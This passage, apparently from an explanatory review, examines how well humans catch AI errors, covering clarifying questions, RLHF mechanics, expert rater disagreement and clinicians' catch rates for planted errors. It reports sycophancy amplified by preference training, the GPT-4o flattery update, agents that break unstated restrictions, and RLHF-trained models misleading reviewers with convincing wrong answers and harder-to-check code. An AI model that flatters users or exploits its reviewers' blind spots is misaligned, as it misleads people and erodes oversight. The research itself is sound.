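| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants who answered the questions were more satisfied and less often requested changes to suit their preferences (11% of cases, against 19%). Their acceptance of correct recommendations was 15 percentage points higher, and some of that increase was justified because those recommendations suited them better. But their acceptance of faulty recommendations was also 13 points higher. The questions made people more willing to accept a recommendation without making them much better at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

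Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm an error does. Suppose these increases stayed the same at other error rates. The questions would then add more accepted errors than accepted correct answers only if over 54% of recommendations were faulty. If accepting an error did ten times as much harm as accepting a correct answer did good, the questions would do net harm once about 10% were faulty. This calculation leaves out any improvement the questions make to the answers themselves, which may be large when a request is vague.

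Most of the extra errors involved parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Among participants who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation unchanged when the broken requirement was in a part that a question had covered. When it was in the part that no question had covered, 43% did so, close to the 39% in the group without questions. Participants also named the fault in a written request less often when a question had covered that part of the decision (23% of cases, against 37%).

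Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion offers one explanation for why people accepted more errors. The exchange about who would install the lock established a shared understanding of that preference, and participants may have then treated the whole installation as settled, including the deadline. Zheng and colleagues offer another explanation: people check a paragraph less closely when it matches their own choice because it looks carefully considered. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, because the paragraphs that followed a question always reflected the participant's answer. Familiarity with the options might also explain some of the faster reading, but not the additional errors people accepted.

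Participants who answered questions opened the supporting sources for 37% of recommendations, against 46% in the other group, and named the planted fault in 30% of faulty cases, against 38%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either. This suggests that people can check less without becoming more trusting overall, so a company that surveys its users about trust might miss a drop in checking. The participants had no personal stake in the decisions, and people might check more carefully when choosing their own lock or, especially, their own medicine.

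### What only the user can supply

Despite this risk, some questions are necessary because the training data doesn't contain the answers. The user knows the purpose of a request, such as whether a message should reassure a patient or persuade him to come in today. The user also knows local facts, such as the clinic's laboratory closing early on Fridays, and has preferences that may not even exist until somebody offers a choice. Better training might help a model guess these things or recognise that it should ask, but the model can't learn from training what this particular user wants today.

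Users have to notice what is missing before they can supply it. Huang and colleagues removed different kinds of information from 48 agent tasks. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the goal, the success rate fell to 12.5%, mostly because the agents didn't finish. The researchers estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised it to 37%.

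When restrictions were missing instead, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but they broke a restriction in 95% of runs and never succeeded fully. This is unsurprising, since they had no way of knowing the missing rules, but it is worrying that they rarely asked. Answers to the questions they did ask would have raised success to only about 3%. Users can see the unfinished work that results from a missing goal, but when a restriction is missing, they get a finished result and may never learn that the agent opened a file it shouldn't have.

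A nurse who knows about a patient's stomach bleed can correct a model's draft that recommends ibuprofen, if she reads it. She is less likely to mention the bleed beforehand, because she may assume the record already contains it. If the model states its assumptions, for example that the patient has no history of bleeding, she can reject a specific claim. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the model has presented its interpretation for her to accept or correct.

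Conversation doesn't help if the user doesn't know the fact either. In a small pilot for their experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error. Users are better able to say what they want than to check the model's factual claims.

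### How long does a correction last?

When the nurse types that the patient means his dose from before the operation, her correction becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply, but it doesn't change the model itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of improving models through written feedback and distinguishes them by how long the effect lasts. Feedback during use affects only the current task unless the software stores it. Feedback that developers use for training changes the model's internal numbers, so it can affect every later conversation.

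The model may therefore make the same wrong assumption when a colleague opens a new conversation tomorrow. The clinic could use software with a memory, which saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the model's input in later ones. This suits lasting facts, such as the laboratory's opening hours. But Tayal and colleagues warn that stored feedback can also preserve mistakes and become outdated. If the nurse's correction records the patient's usual dose and his doctor later changes that dose, the saved note becomes a source of error until somebody updates it.

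## Does training on human feedback reduce errors?

Unlike a user's correction in a chat, a rater's choice between two replies during training affects everyone who later uses the model, even if the rater chose badly. Training on such choices has substantially reduced some kinds of error, including invented details in summaries, but it can also make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. It may also make wrong answers harder to spot, though the best-known experiment on this has serious flaws.

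### How RLHF works

Developers rely on human feedback because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but people can often recognise one. The procedure usually starts with demonstrations, which are good replies that people write to a range of requests. Developers train the pretrained model to imitate them. The trained model then generates two or more replies to each new request, and raters choose the best one or rank them.

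These choices become the training data for the reward model, which gives every reply a numerical score. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe the usual way of linking scores to choices, a formula from 1952 known as the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, raters should prefer each one half the time. They should prefer a reply that scores one unit higher 73% of the time, and one that scores three units higher 95% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until these predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

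Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula, so a high score means a reply is better than the alternatives, not that it is right. The more polite of two drafts can score higher even if both give the wrong dose.

In the last stage, a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise:

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × (distance from the starting model)

The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of different replies have moved from their starting values. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. When that pressure is high, the penalty for drifting is small and the model can move further to increase its reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on a limited number of comparisons and, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain, can give inaccurate scores to text unlike those comparisons. Without the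 penalty, the language model might produce strange replies that happen to score well.

With perfect optimisation, this objective has an exact solution:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Training of this kind therefore reweights replies that the starting model could already produce. If the starting model almost never gives an obscure person's correct birthday, a moderate reward for the correct date will still leave that answer rare.

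### What feedback has improved

The best-known early success is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by training GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people and then on people's rankings of model outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that GPT-3 made things up in 41% of outputs and InstructGPT in 21% on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, such as summarising an article. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of following instructions, so a better prompt could provide part of the benefit.

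The fall from 41% to 21% reflects both kinds of human input, and we can't tell from it how much came from the demonstrations and how much from the reward model. It also measures grounding in a source, which is easier for raters to check than claims about the outside world. InstructGPT still made up facts and sometimes failed to notice that a request had a false premise.

### What developers train on now

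By 2025 and 2026, developers of leading models were combining human comparisons with automatic checks, expert-written rubrics and feedback from other AI models. They seldom publish the proportions.

Automatic checks suit mathematics and code. If a test rewards a faulty program, the test was badly specified and someone can fix it. A reward model, however, may score a false answer highly because it accurately reproduces the raters' preferences.

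A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For a message about chest pain, a cardiologist might require that the reply tell the patient when to call an ambulance. An AI grader can then apply the list to thousands of replies, so the expert only has to write it once. But the grader will reward only what the expert thought to include, and experts may not be aware of every criterion they use.

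*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make a small language model reproduce the scores that each of nine experts gave to business proposals. One method edited the model using a description of the expert's background. When the researchers added the expert's own stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for one. This is weak evidence against rubrics, because the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. The editing method may also work poorly with longer descriptions.

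AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own outputs according to written principles. This is far cheaper than paying raters, and a model that follows a principle about accuracy may be less susceptible to flattery than a tired person. But people still write the principles, and the judging model may have learned its standards partly from earlier human ratings, so it could reproduce biases in those ratings.

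### Why feedback can teach a model to agree

A patient might write that she needs antibiotics for her cold. Agreeing with her may feel kinder than correcting her, but it is less accurate. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution above to work out when training makes this worse. Take the simplest case, in which every reply that agrees with a false belief earns the same extra reward *g* over every reply that corrects it. If a share *p* of the starting model's replies agree, then after training:

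share that agree = *p* × e^(β*g*) ÷ (*p* × e^(β*g*) + 1 − *p*)

With one extra unit of reward and a pressure of 1, a starting share of 30% becomes 0.3 × 2.72 ÷ (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or 54%. A starting share of 1% becomes only 2.7%. The odds of agreement rise by the same factor in both cases, but the model that was nearly certain to correct the user has few agreeing replies to amplify. More pressure erodes this protection:

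| Starting share that agree | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

Raters needn't be very biased for this to happen. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one extra unit of reward for the agreeing reply means they prefer it to the correction 73% of the time. That preference would be enough to move the first model from 30% to 54%.

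Real replies earn many different scores, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement and e^(β × reward) have a positive covariance among the starting model's replies, meaning they tend to go together. Because of the exponential, a few replies with very high scores can matter more than the average.

For example, suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing replies score 1 and the other 10% are so crude that they score −10. Agreeing replies then win about two thirds of comparisons, but their average score is slightly below zero. Very light pressure would reduce agreement a little. At a pressure of 1, the crude replies almost disappear and agreement rises from 30% to 51%, although a developer who looked only at average scores would expect it to fall.

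Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, for instance by having the user suggest an incorrect answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

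The researchers then tested whether the reward model's preference for agreement predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N selects more strongly for what the reward model favours. As N grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the rest. Training on preferences can thus make a model better at correcting some mistakes and worse at correcting others. A separate model was also more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it. The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their reward models private, and those may favour agreement more or less often than the one tested.

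Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions should be most common when the person who wrote the request also judges the reply, so the researchers conjecture, but haven't tested, that ratings from users produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent people.

A well-known failure fits the conjecture. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of its release because it flattered users and endorsed their views too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The person giving such a rating is the one whose belief the reply has just endorsed or corrected. The episode shows that the problem can reach a product with hundreds of millions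 of users, but it does not test the conjecture, because nobody trained an otherwise identical update on independent ratings.

### Can developers subtract the agreement?

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, in which the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the simple example, a penalty of exactly one unit cancels the advantage, so agreement stays at its original 30% but doesn't fall below it.

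Their experiments tested the amplification but not this correction. They instead cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still an open question whether the mathematically smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

Penalising a model for agreeing with users' false beliefs also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses a belief by what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector may just teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. And the developer has to know that the user's belief is false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Developers can know this for arithmetic or settled facts, but then it may be simpler to reward correct answers directly.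 The penalty is hardest to apply to questions where developers have no answer key and therefore depend on raters.

### Does feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

Sycophantic replies exploit what raters like, but a model might also exploit what raters fail to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models, with 7 billion parameters each, before and after RLHF by asking people to judge their outputs.

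In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, who were experienced in reading and answering questions, had three minutes to decide whether it was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid reviewers more for correct judgements.

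They trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

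| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reviewers' approval | +6 points | +9 points | +14 points |
| Reviewers' judgements that were wrong | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approved | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

Training made the models little or no more accurate, but reviewers approved their outputs more often. Approval of wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs. In the first column, reviewers did worse than chance after RLHF.

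Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers look for first. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the full set. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and backed them with more convincing invented evidence.

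For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the answer key for questions and the full set of tests for programs. Accuracy improved, and wrong outputs misled reviewers far less than they did after ordinary RLHF. So the imperfect reward produced the effect, rather than reinforcement learning by itself.

### What was wrong with the experiment

That reward may not have been realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the question-answering task scored arguments about a story without access to the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

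The language model also received little of the story. The software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it found that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. In the critics' rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively for a guess.

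Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Because they had also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason before answering, they ran another version with the same changes but with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. But even with the passages cut, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so that part of the original result apparently depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

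The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, without human reviewers, so they haven't shown that people judge the repaired model's wrong answers any better. In programming, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which might encourage dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect.

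*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that many training systems cut long texts and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read a long document. The reply is partly convincing, because someone who rates a summary of a 60-page report in three minutes is not so different from a reward model that was never given the report. But the team's paper presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF without mentioning either restriction, and a competent developer would try to avoid both.

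Citing 24 points as the typical effect of RLHF would therefore be a mistake. The programming result has held up better, and it supports the narrower conclusion that if developers reward a model for passing the few simple checks people tend to make, its mistakes will increasingly be ones those checks miss. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, so they can't show how strongly that incentive acts on the largest models, with better raters and a mixture of other rewards.

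### When expert raters disagree

Hiring experts improves feedback only if their ratings are consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to messages about mental health, written by four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After training together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

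The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. For all the ratings combined, it was 0.27, so about 73% of the variation came from differences between the raters and from error.

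These figures overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. The correlation is also low when the replies are of similar quality, because there is little real difference to detect. The average deviation between raters was around half a point on the five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their own figures it was marginally higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm). It was lowest for attention-deficit disorder, at 0.461, so the difference between the most and least dangerous topics is real but small.

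The usual remedy for inconsistent ratings is to average more of them:

reliability of an average of *k* raters = *k* × 0.27 ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.27)

With three psychiatrists this gives 0.53. If further psychiatrists resembled these three, nine of them would bring it above 0.75, which researchers call excellent. But a reliable average is one that another panel would reproduce, even if nobody agrees with it.

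The ratings for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" show the problem. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this quality, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the more lenient one gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, a middling rating that neither psychiatrist thought the reply deserved.

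### Which disagreements can averaging fix?

Averaging several ratings reduces noise, the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the same reply again. If a psychiatrist gives a reply a 3 today and a 4 in March, an average of several ratings is closer to the psychiatrist's settled view than either score. Lin and colleagues tested for this noise by asking experts to score some of their business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and all the others had moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit as few as eight, so the exact rate means little. The experts may also have changed their minds about the proposals, which wouldn't be noise. Still, any developer could easily run this test by repeating some ratings.

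Some disagreements are about facts. If two raters have different beliefs about the highest safe dose of a drug, one of them should look it up rather than settle it by vote. Other disagreements arise because raters lack information. The strictest psychiatrist pointed out that raters don't know how isolated a user is or what help the user can reach, both of which affect the risk. Two clinicians who imagine different patients may give different scores even if they agree on how to treat each patient. Adding context to the rating task could remove that disagreement, but a larger panel would only average over the imagined patients.

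The dispute about disclaimers is different, because both psychiatrists applied a consistent standard and had all the information they needed. They disagreed about what an AI system owes its users, and because that is a difference of values, a second look or more patient history will not resolve it.

RLHF handles disagreement between raters badly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer replies that state they come from an AI and 40% prefer replies without the notice. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score difference of 0.4, the same as if all raters shared one standard and one reply were slightly better. If the starting model includes the notice in half of its replies, training at an optimisation pressure of 1 raises this to 60%, which matches the raters. At a pressure of 5 it reaches 88%, so including the notice becomes close to a rule, although nobody decided that it should be one.

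Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes asking raters what is wrong with a reply instead of which reply is better. Cheng argues that errors are separate and checkable, whereas "better" mixes accuracy, tone and much else, so raters can mistake agreement for quality. This position paper has no experiments of its own, but it cites work in which training that only penalised wrong mathematical answers did as well as a standard method. The proposal is sensible for factual errors, but it won't remove differences of values, since one of the psychiatrists regarded a missing disclaimer as a clear fault and the other saw none.

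Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve expert disagreement and learn from it. Such methods would stop developers from mistaking a compromise for a consensus, but each reply must still either include the notice that it comes from an AI or leave it out. Developers could ask raters only whether a reply includes the notice, which any rater can tell by reading it. The developer or the clinic would then have to decide whether replies should include it and take responsibility for that policy.

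## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

To measure how many errors human reviewers catch, researchers need to know in advance which model outputs are wrong, so they usually plant errors and count how many remain after review. In such experiments, doctors have typically caught between a fifth and a half of the errors. Professional transcriptionists, who correct computer-generated text against a recording, have removed more than nine in ten.

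### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of review that clinics rely on when software drafts their replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained an error. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) for a stomach bug.

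At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician fixed all four. The average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so the catch rate was about one third even though coverage was 100%.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that counts edits to measure how well its staff review drafts would therefore overestimate them. Similarly, frequent edits in live pilots don't necessarily mean that clinicians found errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in these pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

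The physicians didn't realize how poorly they had reviewed the drafts. Fifteen of the 20 agreed the drafts were safe to use, although 19 had just sent at least one reply containing an error.

Nobody in this experiment wrote replies without a draft, so we can't tell how many of the errors the drafts caused. A physician who didn't know that the vaccination guidance had changed would have given the old advice anyway. Four errors is also a small sample, and fictional patients may get less attention than real ones. But the physicians knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful than they are on a busy workday.

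### Wrong advice from a machine, or just wrong advice?

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

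Three physicians who didn't know which advice each group had received then scored the reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 85% and the group with flawed advice 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the top-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18 points. These averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the cases where one group received flawed advice was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning.

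The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from help that the second group didn't get. If these physicians would have scored 75% alone, good advice raised their scores by ten points and bad advice did little harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also can't show whether the course was useless, because everybody took it. We know only that trained physicians still followed bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a further remedy on 72 physicians with AI training.

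Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information from any source would lower physicians' scores. If so, the result doesn't show that physicians are especially deferential to machines. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give physicians identical wrong advice and vary only its stated source. Adding a group that gets no advice would show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

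In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run the first part of this design with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

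Wrong advice made the diagnoses much less accurate, and labeling it as an AI's made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the supposed AI's advice as lower in quality but followed it anyway. On this evidence, Zwaan and colleagues are probably right that people don't defer to machines in particular. But in a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. So the label can matter, at least while the supposed AI has made no mistakes.

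For a clinic, this dispute matters more for explaining the errors than for judging the harm, because a wrong draft misleads its reader even if a colleague's wrong opinion would have done the same. Gaube and colleagues also mention a practical difference. Physicians usually ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves, while software can show them its conclusion first, and can do so for every patient.

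The studies that include unaided work suggest that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its normal level. Sánchez describes a smaller experiment, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary screening, but both are for the same cancers.

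### How much does experience help?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists catch errors from a simulated AI. It did not involve language models. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

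| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The right-hand column is effectively the rate at which radiologists caught wrong suggestions. It more than doubles with experience, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The suggestions may not explain the whole fall, because the radiologists never rated these mammograms without suggestions, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. Sánchez adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

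Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers judged 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

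Each of those percentages is based on just 30 readings, too few to conclude that experts are immune. The difference from the mammogram study makes some sense, though. A mark on a scan shows the reader where to look, and a reader who has seen many harmless variations can recognise another. A suggested BI-RADS rating doesn't identify anything to inspect, and neighbouring ratings can be hard to tell apart.

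In Gaube and colleagues' study, the differences between physicians in how often they caught wrong advice look much like what chance alone would produce. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, and the study labels those who got both wrong "susceptible" and those who got both right "critical". Among the radiologists, 28% were susceptible and 28% critical. The published shares imply that radiologists got half of these cases right. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right. The other physicians got about 38% of these cases right, and their split also looks much like chance. A hospital that wanted to select its best reviewers would need to test them on many more than two errors.

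### Where reviewers have done better

The strongest figure in favour of review comes from dictated medical notes. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, report that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues' *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), where they are the shares of notes with at least one such error before and after two rounds of review. Physicians did only the second round.

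Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared each version with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. In one case, the software wrote that a patient agreed with a recommendation when the patient had disagreed.

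| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition software | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 |

The transcriptionists eliminated 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians eliminated about half of what remained. Both figures are net of any errors the reviewers introduced. The physicians' lower rate doesn't show that they are worse at finding errors, because they saw only the ones that a professional had already missed. They also had other work, whereas comparing text with a recording is a transcriptionist's whole job. Half of the physicians took more than 23 hours to sign a note after it came back, by which time they may have forgotten exactly what they had said.

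This is good evidence that human review can work, but weaker evidence about language models. The 2016 software made an average of 38 errors per note, many of them gibberish. Its task was also much simpler, because a recording has one correct transcript, whereas a drafted reply to a patient can be wrong in ways that no recording would reveal.

Physicians have also done fairly well with heart traces. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest, a much higher catch rate than in the drafting experiment. Still, in 10% of cases patients received drugs they didn't need.

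One hospital trial checked whether specialists copied from a chatbot, rather than planting errors for them to catch. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China either to talk to an intake chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist without it. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report listing possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers later trained a classifier to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot, and it did about as well as chance.

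Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't simply adopt the chatbot's content. They may be right, but the study's design made copying difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste it into their notes, and they spent an average of 15 seconds on it. The reports could still have influenced their decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the tool useful for their decisions, and 63 of those especially valued its preliminary diagnoses. If a suggestion occasionally changed a specialist's mind, a classifier that detects overall patterns in a few hundred notes could easily miss it.

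The trial also can't provide a catch rate, because the researchers planted no errors. The reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases and agreed with them in most of the others. This agreement doesn't show how carefully the specialists checked the reports, because a specialist can agree with a correct report without checking it.

### Invented cases and faulty code

Lawyers have an explicit duty to check what they file. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred court decisions about such filings in a public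 list.

A list like this can't be used to estimate what share of invented citations lawyers catch, because it leaves out the fake cases that lawyers deleted before filing and those that neither the judge nor the opposing side noticed. It does show that a professional duty, a real penalty and an easy check are not enough by themselves. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or so whether a case exists, so most of these lawyers probably never looked up the citations. That is a failure of coverage, which better training in spotting errors wouldn't fix.

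Reviewers of computer code can at least run it, but the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment recognized only 70% of the model's incorrect programs as faulty before it was trained with RLHF, and 52% afterwards. These figures are upper limits on the catch rate, since the students didn't have to repair anything.

Running a program reveals only some of its faults. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 scripts for a 2016 statistics contest. Each script had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. Three scripts failed to run, which any reviewer would notice. Of the 17 that ran, eight did about as well as middling entries from human experts, but five made extreme errors. Two of those five were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where 0.8 counts as a large effect.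 The causes were subtle mistakes in the method, such as reweighting the sample incorrectly.

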